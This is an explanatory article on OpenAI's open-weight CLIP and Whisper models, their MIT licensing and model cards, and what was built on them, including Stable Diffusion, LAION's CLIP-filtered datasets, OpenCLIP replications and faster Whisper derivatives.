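# OpenAI's open releases of CLIP and Whisper, and what was built on them

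## What did OpenAI publish, and what did the MIT license allow?

CLIP and Whisper are neural networks from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. CLIP, announced on January 5, 2021, scores how well a piece of text matches an image. Whisper, announced on September 21, 2022, turns recorded speech into text. Anyone could download either model and run it for free. In the same years, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, its large language model, as a remote service but did not publish the model.

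Someone who downloads a model receives a file of weights, the numbers, often hundreds of millions of them, that are set during training and determine the model's output for any input. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machine, study it, train it further or build it into a product, and the developer has no practical way to recall it. A company can instead offer a model only through an API (application programming interface), where customers send inputs to the company's computers and get outputs back, usually for a fee. The company keeps the weights and can change the price, watch for misuse or withdraw the model.

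Most downloadable models are less open than the common label "open source" suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) prefers "open-weight" for models whose developers publish the weights but not the training code or the data. It reserves "fully open" for releases of weights, data and code together, with no restrictions on use. By these definitions, CLIP and Whisper are open-weight models.

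### How CLIP works

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, consists of two encoders, networks that turn an input into a list of numbers called an embedding. One encoder takes images and the other takes text, and both produce lists of the same length, between 512 and 1,024 numbers depending on the version. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings, pictured as arrows in a space of many dimensions, point in the same direction. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and -1 for opposite directions.

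Before training, these similarities are meaningless. OpenAI trained the encoders on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with the text that had accompanied it, so nobody had to label the images by hand. OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement describes the task as picking, from 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets, the one that belongs to a given image. The training program computes the similarity between the image and every snippet, converts the similarities into probabilities, and takes the negative logarithm of the correct snippet's probability as a penalty. It does the same in the other direction, from each text to the images. It then adjusts both encoders to reduce the average penalty, which raises the similarity of matching pairs and lowers that of mismatched ones.

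A small example shows how a finished model classifies a picture. Take one photograph of a dog and three captions: "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a wolf" and "a photo of a cat". Suppose the cosine similarities are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.24. CLIP multiplies them by 100, giving 30, 25 and 24, and puts the results through a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into shares of a whole:

share of caption i = exp(100 × sᵢ) / [exp(100 × s₁) + exp(100 × s₂) + exp(100 × s₃)]

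Dividing every term by exp(30) leaves 1, 0.0067 and 0.0025, which sum to 1.0092, so the shares are about 99.1%, 0.7% and 0.2%. Without the factor of 100, each caption would get roughly a third. CLIP learned this factor in training, and *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced the model, capped it at 100.

In a real example from OpenAI's CLIP code repository, the model receives a picture of a diagram with the captions "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat", and returns 99.3%, 0.4% and 0.3%. These percentages imply that the right caption's cosine similarity to the image was less than 0.06 higher than that of either other caption. The percentages only compare the listed captions with each other, so they add up to 100% even if all three are wrong. Checking whether a text fits an image at all requires looking at the raw similarity.

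This design is useful because the user writes the categories. An ordinary image classifier of the time could assign only a fixed set of labels and needed new training examples to add others. OpenAI reported that CLIP matched ResNet-50, a standard image model, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the 1.28 million labeled images used to train ResNet-50. CLIP did badly on some other tasks: it could hardly count objects, and it read handwritten digits with 88% accuracy, compared with 99.75% for people.

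### How Whisper works

Whisper also has an encoder, but it adds a decoder because its output is text rather than a score. The software moves through a recording in 30-second windows and converts each one into a log-Mel spectrogram, a grid of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. The encoder turns the grid into embeddings. The decoder produces the transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on the audio and the tokens already produced.

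Besides tokens for words, Whisper uses tokens that identify the language, mark the time of a phrase, or set whether the decoder transcribes the speech in its original language or translates it into English. This lets a single network do several jobs for which earlier systems used a chain of separate components.

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio and transcripts from the web, according to *Introducing Whisper* (2022). That included 117,000 hours of speech in 96 languages other than English, with transcripts in the same language, and another 125,000 hours of non-English speech with English translations. OpenAI did not tune the model to any one benchmark. Whisper did worse than specialist models on LibriSpeech, the best-known speech recognition test, but it made 50% fewer errors than they did across a range of other datasets, which is more useful to someone with a noisy recording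 of a meeting.

### What came out, and what OpenAI kept

OpenAI released both models in several versions. Each CLIP version is named after its image encoder. "RN" stands for ResNet and "ViT" for Vision Transformer, and the number after the slash is the width in pixels of the patches a ViT cuts the image into.

| Date | Release | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | CLIP RN50 and ViT-B/32 | 102 and 151 |
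| March 2021 | CLIP RN101 and RN50x4 | 120 and 178 |
| July 2021 | CLIP RN50x16 and ViT-B/16 | 291 and 150 |
| January 2022 | CLIP RN50x64 and ViT-L/14 | 623 and 428 |
| April 2022 | CLIP ViT-L/14 for 336-pixel images | 428 |
| September 2022 | Whisper, five sizes from tiny to large | 39 to 1,550 |
| December 2022 | Whisper large-v2 | 1,550 |
| November 2023 | Whisper large-v3 | 1,550 |
| September 2024 | Whisper turbo | 809 |

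Turbo is a faster variant of large-v3; Real Python's *Whisper* entry notes that it drops the translation function.

OpenAI had its larger CLIP models well before it published them. Its January 2021 announcement mentions a best model that took two weeks to train on 256 graphics processors, a description that fits ViT-L/14, which OpenAI released a year later. In August 2021, *Evaluating CLIP*, by a team at OpenAI (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021), reported tests of bias in ViT-L/14 that outsiders could not yet repeat on the same weights. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI planned these stages from the start. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosts a copy of OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP, a document that sets out the model's intended uses, tests and limits. The copy dates the model to January 2021 and does not list versions or mention a staged release. But a disclaimer identifies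 the copy as modified, so these omissions are weak evidence about the original on GitHub.

OpenAI did not release the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP. It had assembled them from existing collections and its own crawl of the web, using about 500,000 search queries with at most 20,000 pairs for each. In the model card, OpenAI stated that it did not intend the dataset as the basis for "any commercial or deployed model". It did not release the training code either. The paper includes the sentence "We release our code and pre-trained model weights", but the repository's instructions cover only loading, running and evaluating the model. OpenAI described the Whisper release more precisely, promising "models and inference code", which meant the trained models and the code to run them. It did not publish Whisper's training code or the audio and transcripts used in training.

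An outsider can therefore use and modify both models but cannot reconstruct them. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether a given photograph was in CLIP's training set, or remove a class of images and retrain the model to see what changes. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) describes open weights in general as "only the finished artifact", without the blueprint that the word "source" used to imply. OpenAI's releases were still fairly generous by the field's standards at the time. Schuhmann (2022), presenting a public dataset meant to fill the gap, pointed out that OpenAI had released the CLIP models, while later papers on similar systems offered neither data nor models. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) listed OpenAI among the companies with a closed flagship model but noted that the company had disclosed many details of Whisper.

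### The license

The MIT license gives anyone who obtains a copy of the software free permission to use, copy, change, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell it, provided that every copy or substantial portion includes the copyright notice and the license text. It disclaims any warranty and liability. It does not limit who may use the software or for what purpose. The license is approved by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the definition of open source, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains that such licenses cannot restrict use by field of application.

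The README of OpenAI's *Whisper* repository explicitly places the code and model weights under the MIT license. A company may sell a transcription service based on Whisper, retrain the weights and keep the new version secret. If it passes the model on to others, it must include the copyright notice and license text. Developers widely neglect even this requirement. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt (2026) audited 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application and found that only 5.75% of applications preserved compliant notices for the models they used.

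CLIP's licensing is less clear. Its repository has an MIT license file with a 2021 OpenAI copyright, and the index Ecosyste.ms accordingly lists the project as "mit". But the README has no sentence about the weights, and the weights are not in the repository, which takes up 8.72 megabytes, while the file for the 336-pixel model alone takes up 934. The loading function downloads them from a separate OpenAI server. The MIT license grants rights in "this software and associated documentation files", and it is reasonable to question whether that covers the weights. OpenAI's copies of CLIP on Hugging Face don't settle the question, because they have no license tag.

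In September 2026, Cubert put an exact copy of the 336-pixel weights online for users of its imaging software. Cubert tags the license of *OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14@336px checkpoint (mirror)* (2026) as "unknown", on the ground that no explicit statement covers the weights, and offers to take the file down if a rights holder objects.

Most users assume that the MIT license covers CLIP's weights. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) states that it used two of the CLIP models "under MIT License". A user's upload of files for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 on Hugging Face also lists CLIP under the MIT license and links to the license file in OpenAI's repository. This reading is probably right, because the CLIP paper announced the code and weights together, and the licensed code has little purpose except to download and run those weights. Jewitt also argues that license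 files and notices, not metadata tags, determine the legal position, so the missing tag on Hugging Face matters less than it seems to. Whisper's license statement explicitly covers the weights, which could mean either that OpenAI left CLIP's weights out on purpose or that it later corrected an oversight.

It is also unsettled whether copyright protects either model's weights, since a training program computes them and no person writes them. Open-source licenses are copyright licenses, so if copyright does not protect the weights, OpenAI had little to license, and users need no copyright permission from it to use them. People with rights in the images, captions or recordings used for training keep any claims they have, whichever license OpenAI chooses. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) finds no settled consensus on how open-source principles apply to weights.

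### The model card against the license

The MIT license allows any use of CLIP, but OpenAI recommends very few in the model card. It names AI researchers as the primary intended users and puts "any deployed use case of the model - whether commercial or not" out of scope. It advises against even image search in a constrained setting without thorough testing on a fixed set of categories. Surveillance and facial recognition are out of scope however well the model performs, and OpenAI discourages use in languages other than English.

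A test by Agarwal and colleagues supported the warning. They had CLIP sort 10,000 photographs of faces by race and gender, with added labels such as "animal", "gorilla", "thief" and "criminal". CLIP put 4.9% of all the images, and about 14% of those of Black people, into a non-human category. The results depended heavily on the list of labels. According to OpenAI's announcement, adding the label "child" reduced the share of people aged 20 or younger whom CLIP put in a criminal or non-human category from about 32.3% to 8.7%. Testing CLIP with one set of labels therefore gives little assurance about how it will behave with another, and any user can write a new set in a minute. Agarwal and colleagues also found that CLIP could pick the right name for a celebrity's photograph from 100 candidates 59.2% of the time, though nobody had trained it for face recognition.

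Still, the model card is not binding in the way a license can be. A copyright owner can stop others from copying a work, and a license is the owner's promise not to do so as long as the user meets its conditions. The MIT license requires only that copies include the copyright notice and the license text. It does not mention the model card, and a person can download CLIP without agreeing to the card or even seeing it. The developers use "out of scope" for uses they have not tested and do not stand behind. A shop that builds CLIP into its product search goes against OpenAI's advice but breaks no term of the license. Laws on privacy, biometric data or discrimination may still forbid a particular use, whatever the license.

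OpenAI could have chosen a license that restricts use. The license of BLOOM, a language model that a large research collaboration released in 2022, prohibits uses such as surveillance and disinformation, and a user who ignores these prohibitions loses the license. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* treats such licenses as a separate family from the permissive ones. Such a license could have made the card's rule against surveillance a legal condition, though OpenAI would still have had to find violators and sue them.

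CLIP's model card matters more if the MIT license does not cover the model's weights. Users would then have to rely on an implied permission, inferred from OpenAI's decision to put the files online for download. A court deciding how far that permission extends might well look at the card, which describes CLIP as a research output and rules out deployment. This argument does not apply to Whisper, whose weights are explicitly licensed, and it fails if CLIP's license covers the weights, as it is ordinarily read to do.

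The mismatch also appears in models that OpenAI did not make. LAION, a non-profit group that trained its own versions of CLIP, copied the passage on deployed use into its *Model Card for CLIP ViT-L/14*, with the words "As per the OpenAI models". The same file opens with an MIT license tag.

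## How did CLIP feed Stable Diffusion and the LAION datasets?

OpenAI's advice against deploying CLIP did little to limit its use. Hobbyists were making pictures with the model within weeks of its release. By August 2022, its text encoder was part of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download. LAION had also used CLIP to choose the images that Stable Diffusion was trained on.

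### Steering an image generator by its score

A program can use CLIP's score to improve a picture step by step, although CLIP cannot generate images itself. In January 2021 the programmer Ryan Murdock paired CLIP with BigGAN, an existing image generator, and called the result The Big Sleep. A few months later Katherine Crowson paired it with VQGAN, a more flexible generator, in a combination that became known as VQGAN-CLIP. Meanwhile, OpenAI was withholding the weights of DALL-E, its own text-to-image model.

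The generator, G, turns a list of numbers called a latent, z, into an image. The program starts from a random latent and repeats one update several hundred times:

z ← z + η × (gradient of s with respect to z)

Here s is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image G(z) and of the user's text. The gradient measures how a small change to each number in the latent would change the score. The program takes a small step in the direction that raises the score, with a size that depends on η, then generates and scores a new image. Neither network's weights change. Crowson's version scored many random crops of the image at once, because unrecognizable patterns can raise the score of a single view more easily than the scores of many crops.

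Computing the gradient requires CLIP's weights, because it means working backward through the model's layers. If CLIP had been available only as a remote service that returned scores, users would have had to adjust a latent with thousands of numbers more or less by trial and error, one query at a time.

### Reading prompts in Stable Diffusion

The loop was slow because every picture needed its own search. Stable Diffusion does most of the computation during training. Stability AI released it in August 2022 together with Runway, LMU Munich, EleutherAI and LAION, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 is an all-around improved version*.

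CompVis, the Munich research group behind Stable Diffusion, describes the model's design in its *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. An autoencoder first shrinks each training image by a factor of eight in height and width, so a 512-pixel square becomes a 64-by-64 grid with four numbers in each cell. Training adds random noise to the grid, and an image network with 860 million parameters learns to predict that noise with the help of the image's caption. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in a few dozen steps.

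CLIP turns the training caption, or later the user's prompt, into numbers called embeddings. Stable Diffusion v1 uses the text half of CLIP's ViT-L/14 model, which has about 123 million parameters, and its developers kept those weights frozen throughout training. The image network uses the embeddings through cross-attention, which lets it give more weight to different parts of the prompt for each region of the picture. CLIP thus gave the developers a working link between words and visual content that they did not have to train themselves.

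CLIP's text encoder was an imperfect fit for Stable Diffusion, which uses all 77 of the encoder's output vectors, one for each position in the prompt. OpenAI trained only the vector at the end-of-text marker to match images. Each position takes in everything before it, so this vector summarizes the prompt. When a prompt is short, the software fills the empty positions with more end markers, and the image network receives nearly the same summary dozens of times.

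Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, traced some of Stable Diffusion v1.4's copying of training images to this repetition. They gathered 458 prompts that each reliably reproduce a particular training image. The picture usually kept its overall structure when they blanked out the vectors for the prompt's own words, but lost it when they kept only those vectors and blanked out the end marker and the padding. Filling the empty positions with an exclamation mark and blanking out the end marker suppressed the copying without harming image quality. The problem largely disappears in version 2.1, which has a different text encoder and no longer pads with the end marker. The training data also changed, so the v1.4 experiments are better evidence of the cause. OpenAI could hardly have found this fault by testing CLIP alone, since it arises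 only when another network uses the vectors that OpenAI never trained for use.

Stable Diffusion's safety filter also uses CLIP. It embeds each finished picture with CLIP and compares the embedding with 17 fixed vectors for sensitive concepts (Boykis, 2022). If the embedding is too similar to any of them, the software withholds the picture. Boykis came across the filter when it blocked an image of dolphins.

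OpenAI released CLIP under the permissive MIT license, but Stable Diffusion's developers chose a more restrictive license for their model's weights, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, which they adapted from BLOOM's license. It allows commercial use but forbids certain applications, including exploiting minors, spreading false information to harm others, and giving medical advice. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must impose the same restrictions. The MIT license allows CLIP to be included in a more restricted product, and the original encoder remains available from OpenAI without the added terms. CompVis described Stable Diffusion as "intended for research purposes only", and as with CLIP, this stated use is much narrower than what the license allows.

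### Choosing the images

Stable Diffusion's developers also needed billions of captioned images, and no public collection was nearly that large until LAION built one. LAION released its first large dataset, LAION-400M, in August 2021 and LAION-5B in 2022.

For *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with alt text. Alt text is meant to describe an image to blind readers or when the image does not load, but many sites fill it with search keywords or a single word, so it is often useless as a caption. After removing tiny images and texts under five characters, the team had about 50 billion image-text pairs, far too many for people to check.

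LAION used CLIP to filter out pairs whose image and text matched poorly. For English pairs, the team computed the cosine similarity between image and text with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and dropped everything below 0.28. For the rest, they used a multilingual version of CLIP made by other researchers, with a cutoff of 0.26. This removed about 90% of the pairs and left 5.85 billion: 2.32 billion in English, 2.26 billion in other languages, and 1.27 billion with text, such as product names, that the software could not assign to a language. LAION published links to the images with their captions and scores, and users had to download the images themselves.

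Schuhmann and colleagues used a small CLIP model because OpenAI had not released the larger ones when the work began. They suspected that the larger ViT-L/14 would have produced cleaner data. That is plausible, but later research found that a more accurate CLIP model does not always make a better filter.

After this first round of filtering, LAION used CLIP's embeddings again to build a detector for sexual content and a model that predicts how attractive people will find an image. CompVis used the attractiveness scores to select training images for versions 1.2 to 1.4 of Stable Diffusion. Schuhmann and colleagues thanked OpenAI for publishing CLIP's weights, "which allowed us to filter the LAION datasets". They also "strongly" recommended using LAION-5B only for academic research. By then, Stability AI, which helped fund LAION, was selling access to a model trained on the dataset.

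### Rebuilding CLIP

A public dataset let outsiders try to train CLIP from scratch, which OpenAI's release had not allowed. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) did this in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, using OpenCLIP, an open-source training program, on up to 1,520 graphics processors at once. COCO in the table below is a set of captioned photographs, and the score is the share of captions for which the model ranked the right photograph in its top five.

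| Model | Training pairs | ImageNet accuracy | COCO retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 400 million, private | 75.5% | 61.1% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 2.32 billion, LAION | 75.2% | 71.1% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 2.32 billion, LAION | 78.0% | 73.4% |

At the same model size, the replica nearly matched the original on ImageNet and beat it by ten points on retrieval, but it was trained on almost six times as many pairs. When Schuhmann and colleagues trained a ViT-L/14 on 400 million LAION pairs, it reached only 72.8% on ImageNet. On ObjectNet, a harder test that uses photographs people took in their own homes, it scored 59.9% against 69.0% for OpenAI's model. OpenAI's unpublished dataset seems to have been better for classification than the same number of LAION pairs.

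The two families also improved at different rates. Cherti and colleagues fitted the error E to a power law in training compute C:

E = β × C^α

A more negative α means the error falls faster as compute grows. The last two columns show the drop in error, calculated from the exponents, for ten times as much compute.

| Test | α, OpenAI | α, OpenCLIP | Drop, OpenAI | Drop, OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
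| ImageNet | -0.16 | -0.11 | 31% | 22% |
| ImageNet variants | -0.24 | -0.13 | 42% | 26% |
| COCO retrieval | -0.05 | -0.08 | 11% | 17% |
| Flickr30K retrieval | -0.10 | -0.19 | 21% | 35% |

Additional compute improved OpenAI's models more than OpenCLIP's in classification, but less in retrieval. Cherti and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. They used the same architectures as OpenAI and nearly the same training recipe. When they varied the number of pairs per training step, the main remaining difference, results changed by only 0.2 to 0.5%. Their inference is reasonable, though the comparison includes only three OpenAI models.

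OpenCLIP is not an independent replication of CLIP, however, because LAION used OpenAI's own model to filter the training data. Cherti and colleagues suggest that this filtering may explain the retrieval scores. Keeping only pairs with high image-text similarity yields a dataset well suited to matching images with texts. The result therefore shows that outsiders could train a model as good as CLIP when they had CLIP to filter the data, but leaves open whether they could have done so without it.

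In 2023, Meta published MetaCLIP, for which it rebuilt OpenAI's data collection method from the brief description in the CLIP paper. Meta assembled a list of search terms about as long as OpenAI's, kept web pairs whose text contained one of them, and applied the same cap to each term so that common subjects would not crowd out rare ones. It did not use a CLIP model to score the pairs. With 400 million pairs and OpenAI's training settings, Meta's ViT-B/16 reached 70.8% on ImageNet, compared with 68.3% for OpenAI's. This is good evidence that the way OpenAI chose its data was a large part of why CLIP worked.

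### What happened when Stable Diffusion switched encoders

In November 2022 Stability AI replaced OpenAI's text encoder with OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14 in Stable Diffusion 2.0. Stability AI founder Emad Mostaque said the old encoder "was great, but nobody knew what was in it", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted*.

Many users were unhappy with the result. Adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" to a prompt had been a popular way to get dramatic pictures. Rutkowski is a fantasy illustrator who had objected to the copying of artists' styles. *29th November 2022*, a post on Willison's link blog (Willison, 2022), listed the phrase among the old tricks that no longer worked. Images of celebrities were also harder to produce.

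The Algorithmic Bridge claimed, without giving evidence, that Stability AI had stripped artists' names from the image labels. Mostaque denied it. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, he blamed the new encoder: "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not." In *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, Meyer (2022) thought it reasonable to assume the company also wanted to avoid lawsuits.

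The encoder was not the only thing that changed, which complicates Mostaque's explanation. Stability AI also announced in its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* that it had filtered adult content out of the training images. The filter was very strict. LAION's detector gives each image a probability of being unsafe, and version 2.0 used a cutoff of 0.1, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*. Many harmless pictures of people score higher than that.

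Version 2.1, released two weeks later, offers some evidence that the encoder was not the whole problem. It kept the OpenCLIP encoder but raised the filter cutoff to 0.98 and added more training. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), Stability AI reported that the new version "brings back many of the old prompts too" and conceded that the first filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Stability AI was promoting its own product, but it had little to gain from admitting the filter's effect.

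Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, measured part of the difference by estimating how many training images of a person or an artist's work a model needs before it can imitate them recognizably. Versions 1.1 and 1.5 needed 112 images for classical artists, 198 for modern artists and 364 for celebrities. Version 2.1 needed 185, 241 and 527. The researchers attribute the increase to the text encoder, because five models of the first series, all with OpenAI's encoder, had almost identical thresholds for politicians. But those models also had closely related training data, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the encoder from that of the data. The researchers also treated version 2.1 as trained on all of LAION-5B. If the filter removed many pictures of a celebrity, the model saw fewer than they counted, and the true threshold would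 be lower than their estimate.

The filter is probably the main reason version 2.0 was bad at generating people. The encoder seems more likely to explain its trouble with artists' names, since an adult-content filter should remove few paintings of dragons, though at such a strict setting it may have removed some. Settling this would require training the same image network twice on the same data, once with each encoder. One training run took about 200,000 GPU-hours, according to the estimate on the version 2 model card.

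Users had spent months learning which words worked with OpenAI's CLIP encoder, so one with better benchmark scores could not simply replace it. Stability AI brought OpenAI's encoder back in 2023 for Stable Diffusion XL, which uses it alongside a larger one from OpenCLIP.

### What the filter left out and what it let in

Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledged that filtering with CLIP would pass CLIP's flaws and biases on to the dataset. Hong, Kohno and colleagues measured this in *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), using CommonPool, a collection of image-text pairs from the web built for DataComp, a competition to find better ways of filtering data. They scored 12.8 million pairs with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 CLIP model and kept the top 30%, as the DataComp team had done, then compared the pairs they kept with those they discarded.

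Among about 11,000 images with a single detected face, software labeled 42.1% more as male than as female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterward. English captions passed 48% of the time, compared with 30% for all captions. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than those that mentioned other identities. Pictures for sale on stock photo sites passed more often than those from any other kind of site, probably because the agencies write accurate captions. In general, groups that were already scarce in the raw data became scarcer, a pattern Hong and colleagues call "exclusion amplification."

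The pattern has exceptions. Images the researchers' method grouped as Black passed the filter at the highest rate of any racial group, and those it grouped as Asian passed at the lowest. Software guessed all of these attributes, sometimes wrongly. Hong and colleagues also caution that a group's images may come from sites with worse captions, in which case any good filter would produce some of the gap. The language figures don't apply directly to LAION-5B, which used a multilingual encoder and a lower cutoff for text in languages other than English.

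A worse problem was that the filtering let through links to suspected child sexual abuse images. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,200 suspected cases in LAION-5B, and outside organizations confirmed about 1,000 of them. A high CLIP score doesn't indicate that an image is legal. LAION had tried to remove illegal material, but that step also relied on CLIP embeddings. Child protection groups detect known images more reliably by comparing their digital fingerprints with lists of confirmed abuse material.

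LAION took the dataset offline. In August 2024 it published Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from Stanford and child protection organizations. Many of those links were already dead. The correction did not affect copies people had already downloaded or models trained on the old dataset.

### CLIP and its successors

CLIP's image encoder is also used in chatbots that take images as input. LLaVA, an open model from 2023, passes the output of the ViT-L/14 image encoder through a small adapter to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. Many later systems copied this design and created much of the demand for better encoders.

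Several such encoders came out in 2025. Google's SigLIP 2 covers many languages, and its training penalty is calculated for each image-text pair separately, regardless of the other captions in the batch. Meta published Perception Encoder, which also handles video, and MetaCLIP 2, which extends the rebuilt data method to text from around the world. OpenVision, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, comes with its weights and also its training data and code, which OpenAI did not release for CLIP in 2021, so outsiders can inspect and repeat the training. All four outperform the original CLIP on at least some standard tests. Some recent image generators, such as Alibaba's Qwen-Image, process the prompt with a full language model instead of a CLIP-style text encoder.

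Even so, people still download OpenAI's weights in large numbers. Existing image generators, adapters and search indexes work only with embeddings from the encoder they were built with. Another encoder's embeddings are incompatible even if the vectors are the same length, so anyone who replaces CLIP has to retrain the adapter or embed every stored image again.

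## What did developers build on Whisper?

Whisper was a finished tool from the start, whereas CLIP spread mainly as a part of other systems. Developers first worked on making Whisper run on cheaper computers. Others then added functions, shrank the network, or tried to rebuild it from public recordings. Many have also worked on its worst fault, which is that it sometimes outputs sentences nobody spoke.

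### Running the same weights faster

OpenAI's software runs Whisper in Python with PyTorch, a large machine learning toolkit. Georgi Gerganov rewrote it in C and C++ as whisper.cpp, a compact program that runs on an ordinary laptop and that developers can build into their own applications. According to Ecosyste.ms, the whisper.cpp repository dates to September 25, 2022, four days after OpenAI released Whisper. Praat, a program phoneticians use to analyze recordings, now uses whisper.cpp to transcribe speech (Shchupak, *whisper.cpp*, 2026). The faster-whisper project runs Whisper's weights on CTranslate2, an engine designed to run this type of network quickly.

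Both programs can also shrink the model's weights by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Whisper's largest model has 1.55 billion weights, which take up about 6.2 GB at 32 bits each, 3.1 GB at 16 bits and 1.6 GB at 8 bits. A common 8-bit method divides the weights into groups, stores one scale factor per group, and replaces every weight with a whole number from -127 to 127. If the largest weight in a group is 0.50, the scale factor is 0.50/127, or about 0.0039. The program then stores a weight of 0.12 as 30 and later reads it back as 0.118. Some versions use fewer than 8 bits. whisper.cpp's *Whisper model files in custom ggml format* lists the turbo model at 1.5 GiB, or 547 MiB after quantization, which works out to fewer than six bits per weight.

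faster-whisper's *Faster Whisper transcription with CTranslate2* gives the figures below for transcribing 13 minutes of audio. The large-v2 model ran on an Nvidia RTX 3070 Ti graphics card with 8 GB of memory, and the small model ran on eight threads of an Intel Core i7-12700K processor. The weights were 16-bit on the graphics card and 32-bit on the processor, except in the 8-bit rows.

| Software | large-v2, graphics card | small, processor |
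|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's code | 2 min 23 s, 4.7 GB | 6 min 58 s, 2.3 GB |
| whisper.cpp | 1 min 5 s, 4.1 GB | 2 min 5 s, 1.0 GB |
| faster-whisper | 1 min 3 s, 4.5 GB | 2 min 37 s, 2.3 GB |
| faster-whisper, 8-bit | 59 s, 2.9 GB | 1 min 42 s, 1.5 GB |
| faster-whisper, 8-bit, eight pieces at once | 16 s, 4.5 GB | 51 s, 3.6 GB |

On the graphics card, 8-bit weights saved 1.6 GB of memory, about the amount expected from the arithmetic, but hardly any time. The faster-whisper project advertises speeds up to four times those of OpenAI's code. Its table supports that claim for 8-bit weights on the processor, but on the graphics card only when several pieces of audio were processed at once. At 32 bits on the processor, whisper.cpp was faster than faster-whisper and used less than half the memory. This result is more believable because faster-whisper, a competing project, published it.

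Most of the code in whisper.cpp belongs to ggml, Gerganov's library for neural network arithmetic. In March 2023 he used ggml again for llama.cpp, which runs Meta's LLaMA language models on a laptop. Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs for running chatbots at home, build on llama.cpp. In February 2026 Gerganov's company, ggml.ai, joined Hugging Face, where his team still maintains the library as open source. Whisper was ggml's first widely used application, so its release indirectly helped people run language models that compete with the ones OpenAI sells.

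### Added functions and smaller decoders

Whisper marks the times of phrases but does not reliably mark the times of single words, and it does not identify speakers. WhisperX, from researchers at Oxford, adds both features by combining Whisper with other models, without retraining it. A voice detector finds the stretches that contain speech, and Whisper transcribes them. A second speech model, wav2vec2, then matches the transcript to the audio to give each word a start and an end, and another model tells the speakers apart. Journalists and researchers who transcribe interviews need both features.

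In 2023, a team at Hugging Face released Distil-Whisper, a smaller, faster version of Whisper. Most of Whisper's running time goes to the decoder, which runs once per token, while the encoder runs only once per window of audio. The team kept the encoder and cut the decoder from 32 layers to two. They trained the smaller decoder on transcripts Whisper had produced, after discarding those that differed too much from existing human transcripts. They reported that the new model ran 5.8 times as fast as Whisper large-v2, with an error rate within one percentage point of large-v2's on unfamiliar recordings.

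In 2024, OpenAI released turbo, a Whisper model that it said was inspired by Distil-Whisper. OpenAI made it by removing 28 of large-v3's 32 decoder layers and training the model further. Unlike Distil-Whisper, which handles only English, turbo still handles 99 languages.

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. The next table gives average rates for English from *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a running comparison of speech models, as of March 27, 2026. Speed is the length of the audio divided by the time needed to transcribe it.

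| Model | Decoder layers | Error, short clips | Speed, short clips | Error, long recordings | Speed, long recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 32 | 7.44% | 146 | 11.2% | 69 |
| Whisper turbo | 4 | 7.83% | 200 | 11.0% | 148 |
| Distil-Whisper v3.5 | 2 | 7.21% | 202 | 11.7% | 156 |

Removing most of the decoder reduced accuracy surprisingly little, but it also increased speed less than advertised. OpenAI lists turbo as about eight times as fast as the large model on an A100, a data center graphics card. In the leaderboard's tests on the same kind of card, turbo was 1.4 times as fast on short clips and 2.2 times as fast on long recordings. Those tests processed up to 64 clips at once, which probably reduces the decoder's share of the work.

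An average error rate can also hide occasional failures. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested the models in 58 languages and found that turbo got stuck repeating itself on 4.7% of clips, compared with 0.9% for large-v3.

### Rebuilding Whisper from public data

Whisper's 2022 paper describes the 680,000 hours of audio used to train the original models. OpenAI trained large-v3 on 1 million hours of weakly labeled audio, meaning audio with unchecked transcripts of uneven quality, and another 4 million hours that large-v2 had transcribed. OpenAI did not publish or identify the recordings, so outsiders could not reproduce large-v3 from the paper. But they had large-v2's weights, so they could use that model to transcribe their own recordings and train on the results.

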